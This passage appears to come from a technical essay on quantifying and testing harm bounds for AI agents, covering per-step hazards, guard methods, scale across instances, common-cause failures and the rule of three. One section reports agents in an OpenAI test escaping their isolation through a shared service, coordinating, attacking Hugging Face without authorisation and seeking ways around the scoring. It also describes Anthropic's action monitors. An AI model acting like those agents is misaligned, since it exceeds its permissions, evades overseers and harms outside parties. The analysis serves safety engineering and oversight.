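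probability of harm in a 200-action task ≤ δ + 200 × C

To keep this below 0.1%, the operator could set δ to 0.05% and C to 2.5 in a million. But if the true theory had a prior weight of one in a million, α would have to be below 5 in 10 billion. The guard would then have to account for even extremely unlikely theories, and would probably block a great deal. If the guard also discarded its data and started over with each task, δ would apply to every task separately.

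The threshold has to suit the length of the run. Bengio and colleagues note that if every action had a 10% chance of harm, the chance of harm over 25 actions would be about 93%. Over 200 actions, fewer than one run in a billion would be harmless. They also tested the guard in a simple simulation, in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with random rewards. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps and ended in an "explosion" if a reward was too high. Even a guard with access to the true chance of harm allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%.

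In the simulation, the guard rejected almost every action when α was very low, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent.

The guarantee requires that the true theory be among those considered, with a prior weight above zero, and that the guard calculate the weights correctly. Bengio and colleagues list as open problems how to calculate them efficiently and how to correct for the errors of a neural network that estimates them. The bound in their version for independent draws from one fixed distribution holds only once the guard has seen enough data. The theorem doesn't specify how much, so an operator can't use it for a particular task.

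### An average over steps

*CORA*, the guard for phone agents, has a simpler guarantee that needs no theories about the world. The operator starts with a set of past steps labelled harmful or harmless. For each threshold, the operator counts the harmful steps the guard would have let through, adds one, and divides by the total number of steps plus one. The guard uses the highest threshold that keeps this fraction within the chosen limit.

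The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the new step and the labelled steps could swap places without changing their joint distribution. Under this assumption, the expected share of steps that are both harmful and allowed through is at most the limit. The paper describes a 1% limit as meaning that at most 1% of the actions the agent carries out by itself are harmful, but the formula divides by all proposed actions. If the guard blocked half the proposals, up to 2% of the actions that went ahead could be harmful.

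For tasks like those in the calibration data, a 1% limit caps the average at two harmful actions per 200-action task. At that average, the share of tasks with harm could be anywhere from 1%, if those tasks contain 200 harmful actions each, to 100%, if every task contains two. The multiplication formula gives 87%, but *CORA*'s guarantee doesn't support that figure because the guarantee covers an average, not the chance of harm after a given history.

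If a task took 200 steps and the operator wanted at most one task in 1,000 to cause harm, the limit per step would have to be 5 in a million. Since the formula adds one to the count of harmful steps, this requires at least 200,000 labelled steps, even if the guard lets no harmful step through. One *CORA* experiment used 1,075 calibration steps and a limit of 5%, which would allow an average of ten harmful steps per task. With so few calibration steps, the lowest limit the method could support is about 0.09%, or roughly one harmful step in every five tasks.

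Steps from the same run are rarely exchangeable, because what an agent does at step 150 depends on the 149 steps before it. *CORA* keeps blocks of related steps together when splitting its data, and leaves a better treatment of long runs to future work. The guarantee also stops applying when the tasks change. It did not cover a separate benchmark of 150 harmful tasks, because those tasks did not come from the calibration data. On that benchmark, the harm rate was 4.37% with *CORA* and 3.58% for the AutoGLM phone agent without a guard, although *CORA* handled 80% of the tasks correctly, compared with 44% for AutoGLM.

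### A limit on the hazard at every step

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent with access to a general-purpose computer will run a dangerous program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can decide this, but in the worst case it needs an impractical amount of computation. They therefore offer several weaker definitions of safety as a starting point for discussion.

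One of these is a hazard rate. An agent is safe at level λ over h steps if, for every input that could lead to a dangerous request within h steps, the chance of the first dangerous request at any step, given none before, is at most λ. The definition doesn't specify which steps it covers, but the natural reading is the first h. The multiplication formula applies, so if λ is 5 in a million and h is at least 200, a 200-action task has at most a 0.1% chance of a dangerous request. Because the limit holds for every input, it also covers the dangerous long tasks in the earlier example, but only for their first h steps.

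It is hard to show that an agent meets the definition. Franco and Gershenson give no method for this, and their formal setting assumes an agent that always does the same thing with the same input. For such an agent, the hazard at any step is either 0 or 1, so a λ below 1 means that no input leads to danger within h steps. That is the strict safety property they have just shown is hard to check. The definition is useful only if the agent's choices are partly random, as a language model's usually are, and the probability is taken over those choices.

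They also consider but reject a definition that limits the share of an agent's steps that include a dangerous request. An agent could be certain to do something dangerous and still get a nearly perfect score, since one dangerous request among very many steps is a tiny share. With a limit of one in a million, a 200-step task would allow 0.0002 dangerous requests, which their formula rounds up to one, so an agent that made one dangerous request in every task would pass.

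Another of their definitions limits the probability of any dangerous request within h steps, taken over the inputs that users are likely to give. If h covers the whole task, this is already a bound per task and needs no conversion. But as they point out, it gives no protection against an attacker who chooses the input.

### Is the rate constant?

The exponential formula is exact only if the hazard rate is constant. METR's data on how often agents complete tasks of different lengths can be used to examine whether it is, but the data record task failures, which are usually not harm events, and measure task length in human-hours.

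Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant rate of failure per human-minute fitted these data about as well as METR's more complicated curve. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square its success rate, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour tasks. A simple explanation would be that a task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

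A constant rate also predicts that the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

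Hamilton (2026) objected that hazards are rarely constant in other fields. Human mortality, for example, falls after infancy and rises again in old age. He fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k for how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1.

Every model had a k below 1. In his February 2026 post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant hazard and put k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, a constant hazard predicts 99% success on tasks of up to 52 seconds, while a k of 0.6 predicts it only up to 3 seconds. Estimates for very reliable performance also depend on the type of curve. Ord notes that the task length for 99% success is a twentieth as long under the Weibull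 curve as under METR's, and that the data don't show which is right.

#### Different tasks can imitate a falling hazard

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, disputes that the agent's behaviour can be inferred from the curve. No task in METR's data appears at two lengths, so a curve across tasks can't show whether the hazard falls during a task or the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones, each with a constant hazard. Ord had raised the possibility of a mixture in a footnote to his first paper.

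Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, averaging 2 failures an hour, and half are easy, averaging 0.1. Agents then complete 52% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, that result would imply 27% for two-hour tasks, but the agents complete 42% because most of their successes are on easy tasks. The failure rate therefore appears to fall with time, although it is constant within each task.

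Zhao proposes testing whether the hazard is constant within a task by running the same task twice. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty. In the example, both have a probability of 42%. If two successes are as likely as one success at a task less than twice as long, the hazard rises during the task. If the equally likely task is more than twice as long, the hazard falls.

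Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, with 33 models in the older and 20 in the newer. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the results for the five strongest models suggested a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer release, five strong models allowed this comparison, and the results suggested a rising hazard for three of them. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the results suggested a rising hazard for none.

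An independent calculation in a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, supports the same conclusion. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 times shorter than the length at which a single run succeeds half the time. With constant hazards, it would be four times shorter.

These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. Runs of the same task must be independent apart from the task's difficulty, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. Any remaining correlation between runs would make the hazard seem to rise. A rising hazard could also mean only that long tasks are harder for AI than the time they take humans suggests. The paper has one author, who reports checking the proofs but left much of the derivation and code to AI assistants. The paper's conclusion that METR's curve alone cannot show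 that the hazard falls within a task is better supported than its estimates, because that conclusion follows from well-known results on mixtures.

#### What this means for a harm bound

In the simulated tasks of *SAFETYDRIFT*, the chance of a violation within 5 steps was 27%. A constant rate per step would turn that into 47% within 10 steps and 72% within 20, each about 6 points below the fitted model's estimate. The chance of a violation per step is lower at the start because an agent has to reach sensitive data before it can leak them.

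An operator can also estimate the hazard at each step directly, rather than infer it from tasks of different lengths. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that can end a 20-step episode early by making a claim. Its model estimates a separate baseline chance for each step that an agent that has not yet made the claim will make it, and adjusts for experimental conditions. Runs that reach step 20 without a claim still count as evidence for all 20 steps. For harm, the operator would divide the number of first harm events at each step by the number of runs that reached that step without harm. The sum of these fractions over all steps is an upper limit on the risk per task. As with the rate per task, the operator should calculate this limit separately for each kind of task.

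The shape of the hazard matters most when a company uses an agent on longer tasks than it has measured. The table starts from a measured risk of 0.02% for 200-action tasks and extrapolates with three values of k: 0.6 (Ord's figure), 1 (a constant hazard) and 2 (close to Zhao's median for the strongest models in the newer data). These values come from task failure, so they are only illustrative for harm events.

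| Actions in the task | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Rising hazard (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.005% | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| 200 (measured) | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| 2,000 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 2% |

For tasks ten times as long as those measured, the estimates differ by a factor of 25. Assuming a constant rate understates the risk of long tasks if the hazard rises during a task, and of short tasks if it falls. Until an operator has data on the hazard at each step, a bound measured on 200-action tasks should apply only to tasks of about that length.

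## Accounting for machine speed and many instances

A bound can stay true for years while the harm from a service grows many times over, because a company can run its agents faster and can run more of them. For any service,

harm events per hour = instances × actions per instance-hour × harm rate per action

The example service has 1,000 instances that each take 600 actions an hour. With a harm rate of one in a million actions, it causes 0.6 harm events an hour. Running the instances ten times faster, or running ten times as many, would raise that to six an hour.

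The formula treats changes in speed and in the number of instances alike, but they cause different problems. Speed mainly affects how much damage a fault does before somebody stops it. The number of instances affects whether harm events happen one at a time or all together, and whether instances can jointly do something that none could do alone.

### Ten times the speed

A faster agent can cause more harm per hour and still meet a bound per action. A bound per instance-hour gets stricter as the agent speeds up. At 600 actions an hour, a limit of one harm event per million instance-hours allows 1.7 harm events per billion actions. At 6,000 actions an hour it allows 0.17, so each action has to be ten times safer.

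The effect on the yearly total depends on whether the company uses the extra speed to do the same work with a tenth of the instances or to do ten times the work with all of them.

| | Today | Ten times faster, same work | Ten times faster, ten times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Actions a year | 5.3 billion | 5.3 billion | 52.6 billion |
| Harm events a year allowed by one per million actions | 5,256 | 5,256 | 52,560 |
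| Harm events a year allowed by one per million instance-hours | 8.8 | 0.88 | 8.8 |
| Harm events a year allowed by one per million service-hours | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

If agents become ten times faster but the total amount of work stays the same, the bound per action gives the sensible answer, because customers get the same work with the same amount of harm. Under the hourly bound, a company that just met its limit before the speedup would now be at ten times its limit. It could comply again by slowing the agents down and running more of them, which would help nobody.

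If the company does ten times the work, a per-action bound allows ten times the harm. Only a limit per service-hour keeps the total allowed harm the same however much work is done. To apply it, the operator has to divide the yearly allowance by the expected number of actions, and recalculate whenever the speed or the number of instances changes.

If outside attacks arrive at a steady rate, a faster agent faces no more of them per hour than a slower one. But each successful attack may do more damage, because the faster agent takes more actions before anybody notices.

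### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a fault at machine speed at the American trading firm Knight Capital. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock market. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, some customer orders activated an old program on the eighth server. The program could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders to the market.

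In 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight Capital's trading system made more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million and reports that it nearly bankrupted the firm. Knight averaged about 1,500 trades a second and lost about $10 million a minute. A clerk who entered a wrong order every ten seconds would have made 270 mistakes in the same time.

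Before trading began, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, but that activated the old program on those servers too and made the problem worse. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the monitoring tool relied on people watching the screen.

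An engineer who counted faults would record one harm event at Knight, while one who counted unwanted trades would record about 4 million. The loss depended on the trades. For a hazard like this,

harm events a year = faults a year × harm events per fault

Testing and careful releases reduce the number of faults. The number of harm events each fault causes depends on the system's speed and how long it takes to stop.

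### Stopping before a person can

Suppose a fault in the example service makes one action in 1,000 harmful. The service takes 10,000 actions a minute, so it causes ten harm events a minute. A monitor raises the alarm after 20 harm events, which takes two minutes. A person then needs 15 minutes to read the alarm, understand it and switch the service off, during which the service causes another 150 harm events.

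| How the service stops | Harm events per fault, today's speed | Harm events per fault, ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| A person stops it 15 minutes after the alarm | 170 | 1,520 |
| It stops automatically at the alarm | 20 | 20 |

When the service runs faster, the monitor detects its 20 harm events sooner, but the person still needs 15 minutes to react. To keep the damage at 170, the person would have to react in a minute and a half.

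An automatic stop makes the damage per fault independent of speed if the monitor can recognise the harm, though a faster service may still have more faults a year. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, lists controls that halt a system when it behaves aberrantly among the lessons of the SEC's order. The market access rule, which Knight broke, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. These limits work at any speed because they cap an amount of money, not a length of time.

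A stopping rule also has to count harm events across all instances. Suppose the company counts them separately for each instance and switches an instance off after 20. With the same fault, each instance causes 0.6 harm events an hour, so it runs for about 33 hours before it is switched off. By then the 1,000 instances have caused 20,000 harm events, whereas a shared counter would have stopped them all after 20.

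If each of 1,000 instances may pay out up to €10,000 a day without approval, the whole service may pay out €10 million a day. An operator who wants to cap the loss from one fault at €100,000 needs a single limit on total payments across all instances.

### Thirty thousand agents at once

Companies already run agents in numbers that make these totals large. In September 2026, Anthropic published a set of figures about its own operations, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

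If that many ran round the clock, Anthropic's agents accumulated about 22 million instance-hours in August. The British authority that set Concorde's target used a benchmark of 10 million flight hours, which the agents would pass in two weeks at that rate.

A bound per instance doesn't limit the total number of harm events across all instances. For example, a limit of 10⁻⁵ harm events per instance per year allows a single instance an average of one harm event every 100,000 years.

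- With 1,000 instances, it allows one in 100 years.
- With 30,000 instances, it allows one in about three years.
- With 10 million instances, it allows 100 a year.

To cap the total at one harm event in 100 years, the operator would have to divide that allowance by the number of instances. At 30,000 instances, each could cause at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ harm events a year.

Anthropic's other figures show how many events a low rate can produce at this scale. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, which is more than 21,000 in the month, or about one every two minutes. This count doesn't give a harm rate, because the monitor stopped these actions, some were presumably harmless, and the count leaves out any dangerous decisions that the monitor missed.

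A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these go to people. If Anthropic ran ten times as many agents under the same rules, people would have to review about 500 a week. The company would then have to hire more reviewers or raise the threshold so that people see a smaller share of the cases.

### When copies fail together

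If 1,000 instances each average 10⁻⁵ harm events per year, the expected total is 0.01 events per year, whether or not the instances fail independently. Dependence changes how those events are spread over time.

If the instances fail independently, the chance that at least one causes harm in a given year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^1000, or about 1%. When that happens, there is almost always just one harm event. If the instances are fully dependent, so that all fail or none does, the chance of any harm is only 0.001%, but a failure produces 1,000 harm events at once.

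Failures of real instances fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared. Copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same blind spots, but they work on different tasks with different inputs. Reliability engineers often describe such cases with the *beta factor*, the share of each unit's failures that are *common-cause failures*, meaning they come from a cause common to all units. In the simplest beta-factor model, a common cause makes every unit fail, and all other failures are independent.

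| Share of failures with a common cause | Expected harm events a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of 1,000 at once in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.995% | practically zero |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.985% | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.896% | 1 in a million |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 |

The third column hardly changes between 0% and 10%, so an operator who watches only the chance of some harm wouldn't notice a common cause. The last column rises from practically zero to one in a million. Without a common cause, the chance that all 1,000 instances fail in the same year would be 10⁻⁵ to the power of 1,000.

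A bound on the chance of any harm also gives companies a perverse incentive to make their instances more alike. By that measure, the fully dependent service looks 1,000 times safer than the independent one, although it causes the same amount of harm on average and causes it all in one day.

A bound on the expected number of harm events counts 1,000 harms at once the same as 1,000 separate ones. That is appropriate when the two are about equally bad, but harms that happen at once are often worse. Suppose a company's staff can reverse up to 600 wrong payments a day, and any payment not reversed that day is lost. If 1,000 instances each make one wrong payment at different times, staff can reverse them all, but if they all do so on the same day, 400 customers lose their money. This operator also needs a limit on the probability of more than 600 wrong payments in one day.

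Running different models can help with that second limit. If half the instances used a model from another developer, and the two models failed independently of each other, the chance of a mass failure would double to 2 in 100,000 a year, but each failure would involve 500 payments, which staff could reverse. The expected number of harm events would stay at 0.01, so using different models doesn't reduce the average harm. Models from different developers may share training data and weaknesses, so the assumption of independence needs evidence.

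An easier measure is to give an update to ten instances first. A fault that appears within a day then affects ten instances instead of 1,000. This doesn't catch a fault that needs a trigger, such as a certain date or an attacker's message. Two versions also run side by side for a while, and Knight's losses began with an accidental mixture of this kind.

### How other fields moved from one unit to the whole

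Regulators in other fields have had to decide whether a limit on each machine is enough when there are many machines. Aviation, nuclear power and satellites show different stages of the move beyond per-machine limits.

The FAA widens the group over which it counts as the severity of a failure condition rises. Its terms for probability have definitions in words as well as numbers:

| Term | Definition in words | Most severe failure condition it permits |
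|---|---|---|
| Probable | Expected at least once in the life of each aircraft | Minor |
| Remote | Not expected in the life of each aircraft, but possible several times over the lives of a number of aircraft of the type | Major |
| Extremely remote | Possible a few times over the lives of all aircraft of the type | Hazardous |
| Extremely improbable | Not expected over the lives of all aircraft of the type | Catastrophic |

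The FAA considers a single aircraft for minor failures and every aircraft of the type that will ever fly for catastrophes. The verbal definition for a catastrophe, that it is "not expected" to occur, therefore becomes stricter as a type sells more and flies more hours, while the numerical limit stays at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A failure condition exactly at that limit has an expected 0.05 occurrences if the type flies 50 million hours in total. If the type flies a billion hours, the expected number is one, and "not expected" is no longer a fair description.

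The FAA also acknowledges a gap between its aim and its procedure. It aims for no catastrophic failure condition to occur on any airliner the rule covers, but it decides on applications for a *type certificate* (its approval of a design) one at a time. The total risk across all types can therefore grow as manufacturers design more of them.

Nuclear safety limits have traditionally applied to each reactor. A common American benchmark for severe core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor-year. A site with six reactors at that level has six times the expected number of damaged cores of a site with one. Reactors at the same site can also fail from a shared cause. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors within days. If three reactors at the benchmark level failed independently, the chance that all three would suffer core damage in the same year would be one in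 a trillion.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a rule about shared failures long before that. Its siting regulation, 10 CFR 100.11, governs the size of the protective zones around reactors whose builders applied before 1997. If an accident in one reactor on a site would not start an accident in another, the operator calculates the zones for each reactor separately. If the reactors are connected closely enough for one to affect the safety of another, the operator has to assume that all of them release radioactive material at the same time. The operator may relax that assumption according to how closely the reactors are connected and how likely simultaneous accidents are.

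*Technical Approach to Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Multiple Reactor Units*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2019, gives a method for analysing several reactors together. Suppose two reactors at a site each suffer core damage once in 100,000 years on average, and half of each reactor's accidents have a shared cause that damages both. The site then has 1.5 accidents per 100,000 years but two damaged cores. If an analyst reports only the number of accidents, the site looks safer as the reactors become more dependent. The same happens with AI instances if an analyst reports only the chance of at least one harm.

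The *US Government Orbital Debris Mitigation Standard Practices* limits the risk that debris from a falling satellite injures or kills somebody to one in 10,000 per satellite. That limit made sense when satellites fell one by one. The 2019 edition added that operators of constellations of 100 or more satellites should also limit the cumulative risk to people from all re-entries, but it doesn't set a number for that total.

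In 2023 the FAA reported to Congress that falling debris from large satellite constellations could injure or kill 0.6 people a year by 2035, or about one person every two years, if the constellations grew as planned and parts of the satellites survived re-entry. SpaceX, which operates the largest constellation, disputed the second condition and said that its satellites burn up completely. The dispute is about the risk from each satellite, not about multiplying that risk by the number of re-entries. For example, 6,000 re-entries a year with a one-in-10,000 risk each would also give 0.6 casualties a year.

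The closest AI counterpart of an aircraft type is a model together with the software around it, wherever it runs. Suppose that 500 companies use the same model, and each limits its own service to one harm event in ten years. The model can then cause 50 harm events a year while every company meets its limit. If the companies reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer is best placed to limit the total because it can count the traffic. If the developer has published the model for download, nobody knows how many instances exist.

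Frequent releases raise a similar problem. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months. If each version gets an allowance of 0.1 harm events over its life and the developer releases four versions a year, the allowances add up to 0.4 harm events a year. A single limit per calendar year for all versions avoids this.

### When instances work together

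In the cases so far, each instance caused harm by itself, even when many did so at the same time. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI showed that instances can also cause harm together.

To test how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages through a shared service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

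METR writes that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. One reason is that some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

Many instances also had the same reason to do the same forbidden thing, although the two reports differ somewhat on what that reason was. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI describes an attempt to find the solutions. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these were probably impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board came from this group. Many agents also wrongly believed that the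 scoring program would check how they had reached their answers, and they looked for ways to get around this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built one.

The incident doesn't yield a harm rate for ordinary services. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and its most active agents ran on an internal model it did not intend to release. In a later test, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. METR had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse the records. But the basic finding, that hundreds of instances coordinated despite their operator's attempts to separate them, doesn't depend on fine details.

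People also reacted slowly. A monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day connected it to the attack.

When instances cooperate, expected harm events still add up, but the rate per instance depends on how many other instances there are. The total can therefore no longer be found by multiplying a fixed rate by the number of instances, as this section has done so far. For example, suppose each instance alone causes 10⁻⁵ harm events a year, and each pair of instances that can communicate causes a further 10⁻⁸ a year. If all n instances can communicate, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the harm from pairs grows roughly with the square of n.

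| Instances | Harm events a year from single instances | Harm events a year from pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

With ten instances, cooperating pairs account for less than half a percent of the harm, and no realistic test would detect their contribution. Scaling the rate for ten instances up to 30,000 would predict 0.3 harm events a year, a sixteenth of the true figure. These rates are invented, and real cooperation may need larger groups or a coordinator, which could make the harm grow even more steeply. The harm could also level off once there are enough agents for the job.

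Isolating instances from each other works well in this model. If the operator divides 30,000 instances into isolated groups of ten, the number of pairs that can communicate falls from 450 million to 135,000, and those pairs cause about 0.001 harm events a year. But if all the groups depend on the same barrier, one failure removes the isolation for all of them. A 1% chance that the barrier is down for a whole year adds 0.045 expected harm events, more than 30 times what the isolated pairs cause. At OpenAI, the weak point was a service that supplied software packages to all the agents.

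Harm that agents cause jointly also has to be counted once. If an operator checks the agents' records one by one and marks each participant in the attack, it gets about 700 harm events, although the agents attacked one company. It could also get too few, because the record of an agent that only passed on information may show nothing that looks like an attack. As with batches of payments, the remedy is to count at the receiving end, so that an intrusion into one company's systems is one harm event, however many agents took part.

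The exposure for that event is the combined operation of all the instances that could have joined in. For the July test, this includes all the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, because any of them might have found the message board. Counting only the 700 attackers would overstate the rate for a typical agent, and dividing by a single agent's hours would be meaningless because no single agent carried out the attack. For harm of this kind, the operator should state a bound per service-year, along with the largest number of instances it covers and the conditions that keep those instances isolated from one another.

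## Testing whether the bound is met

An operator who has set a limit per service-year still has to show that the service stays below it, usually with a long period of operation without harm. The strength of that evidence depends on how much operation the period covers and how many separate trials it contains.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a harm event. If each trial has a probability p of harm, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The value of p at which that chance is exactly 5% is the 95% upper limit, and for large n it is approximately

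95% upper limit ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 1,000 clean tasks, for example, the limit is 0.3% per task. A system with a higher rate would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%.

The rule also works for hours or years if harm events arrive independently at a constant rate, with the amount of exposure in place of n. Suppose the company in the example wants to show that its service causes at most 0.01 harm events per service-year, or one a century. It needs 3 / 0.01 = 300 years' worth of traffic without harm. Writing the limit in another unit doesn't change that:

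| Unit | Limit equal to 0.01 harm events per service-year | Clean units needed | Years of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1.9 per trillion | 1.6 trillion | 300 |
| Task | 3.8 per 10 billion | 7.9 billion | 300 |
| Instance-hour | 1.1 per billion | 2.6 billion | 300 |
| Episode | 9.1 per billion | 330 million | 300 |
| Service-hour | 1.1 per million | 2.6 million | 300 |

A supplier who reports 1.6 trillion harmless actions has the same evidence as one who reports 2.6 million harmless service-hours, because counting actions instead of hours multiplies the count and divides the limit by the same factor.

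The company could finish in three years by testing 100,000 instances instead of 1,000. It could also accept a looser limit of one harm event in ten years, which takes 30 years' worth of traffic to test.

A system that meets the limit can easily fail the test. If it causes harm at exactly the limit of 0.01 events a year, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 years without one. A system ten times safer than the limit has a 74% chance of passing.

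One harm event raises the required test length from 300 years to 474, and two raise it to 630. Planning for 300 years and then extending the test if a harm event occurs makes the test less strict. With one such extension, a system exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a tool called optstop that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves computing time, but an operator testing a harm bound has to fix the stopping rule in advance and include it in the calculation.

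The test also counts only the harm that somebody notices. If reviewers catch half of all harm events, the company needs 600 clean years. The count starts again with each new version of the model, because each version is a new system. A developer that replaces its model every three months can collect at most three clean months on each version, which supports a limit of 12 harm events a year.

### What counts as one trial

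The rule of three requires independent trials. Actions in the same task are rarely independent, because they share a request, a conversation history and any mistakes the agent has already made.

Suppose an operator tests an agent on 15 tasks of 200 actions each and finds no harm. Dividing 3 by the 3,000 actions gives a 95% upper limit of 0.1% harmful actions. But suppose the agent misunderstands one task in ten, and half its actions in such a task are harmful. The true rate is then 5% per action, 50 times the claimed limit, yet the agent would complete all 15 tasks without harm 21% of the time. A valid 95% limit would fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

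This test has 15 trials, so it shows only that harm occurs in at most 18% of tasks. With so few trials, the exact calculation gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n. Every action in a harmful task could be harmful, so the limit per action is also 18%.

Statisticians can correct for related trials if they know how strongly the outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two actions in a task, 200 actions provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones. But they can't estimate the correlation from a test with no harm events, so it is safer to treat the whole task as one trial.

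Tasks can also affect each other if the agent carries over notes, files or logins. The natural trial is therefore the episode, because a complete reset prevents one episode from influencing the next. An operator could instead reset the agent before every test task and count each task as a trial, but this works only if the real service also resets between tasks. Otherwise, the test would miss any harm that builds up over the 24 tasks of an 8-hour episode.

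Repeating the same test adds less than it seems to. An operator that runs 100 prompts 1,000 times each has 100,000 runs but only 100 prompts. The agent could always cause harm on up to 3% of the prompts it might receive, and the test could still have missed all of them. AISI's HiBayES is a statistical framework for evaluations whose data are grouped in this way.

Even the outcomes of separate episodes may be correlated, since copies of one model share its faults. No choice of trial removes this correlation. An operator can only spread the test over many kinds of task, dates and conditions, so that a shared fault is more likely to appear.

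### Tests that don't match the traffic

The trials also have to come from the same mix of work as the real service. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to include a mismatch between the two in the calculation. Its example is a component that recognises stop signs for a car on public streets in Germany. The component may miss at most 0.2% of them, and the developer wants 99.99% confidence that it meets this bound. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149. Since 0.2% of 100,000 is 200, the confidence requirement lowers the limit by about 50 misses.

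But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test every such situation, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component fails on every input from outside the intended setting. If 0.05% of inputs come from outside, the component can miss only 0.15% of the others. The same method then reduces the number of misses allowed in the test to about 106.

If a developer assumes that every task outside the tested range causes harm, a very low limit allows almost no such tasks. The example company allows itself one harm event a century, so it could accept only one such task a century, out of 2.6 billion. No operator could promise that for an agent that takes requests from the public. A developer therefore needs evidence about how the agent behaves on unfamiliar tasks, or a mechanism that recognises them and stops the agent.

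### Why testing alone cannot show one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA. By the rule of three, showing that software meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one copy. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

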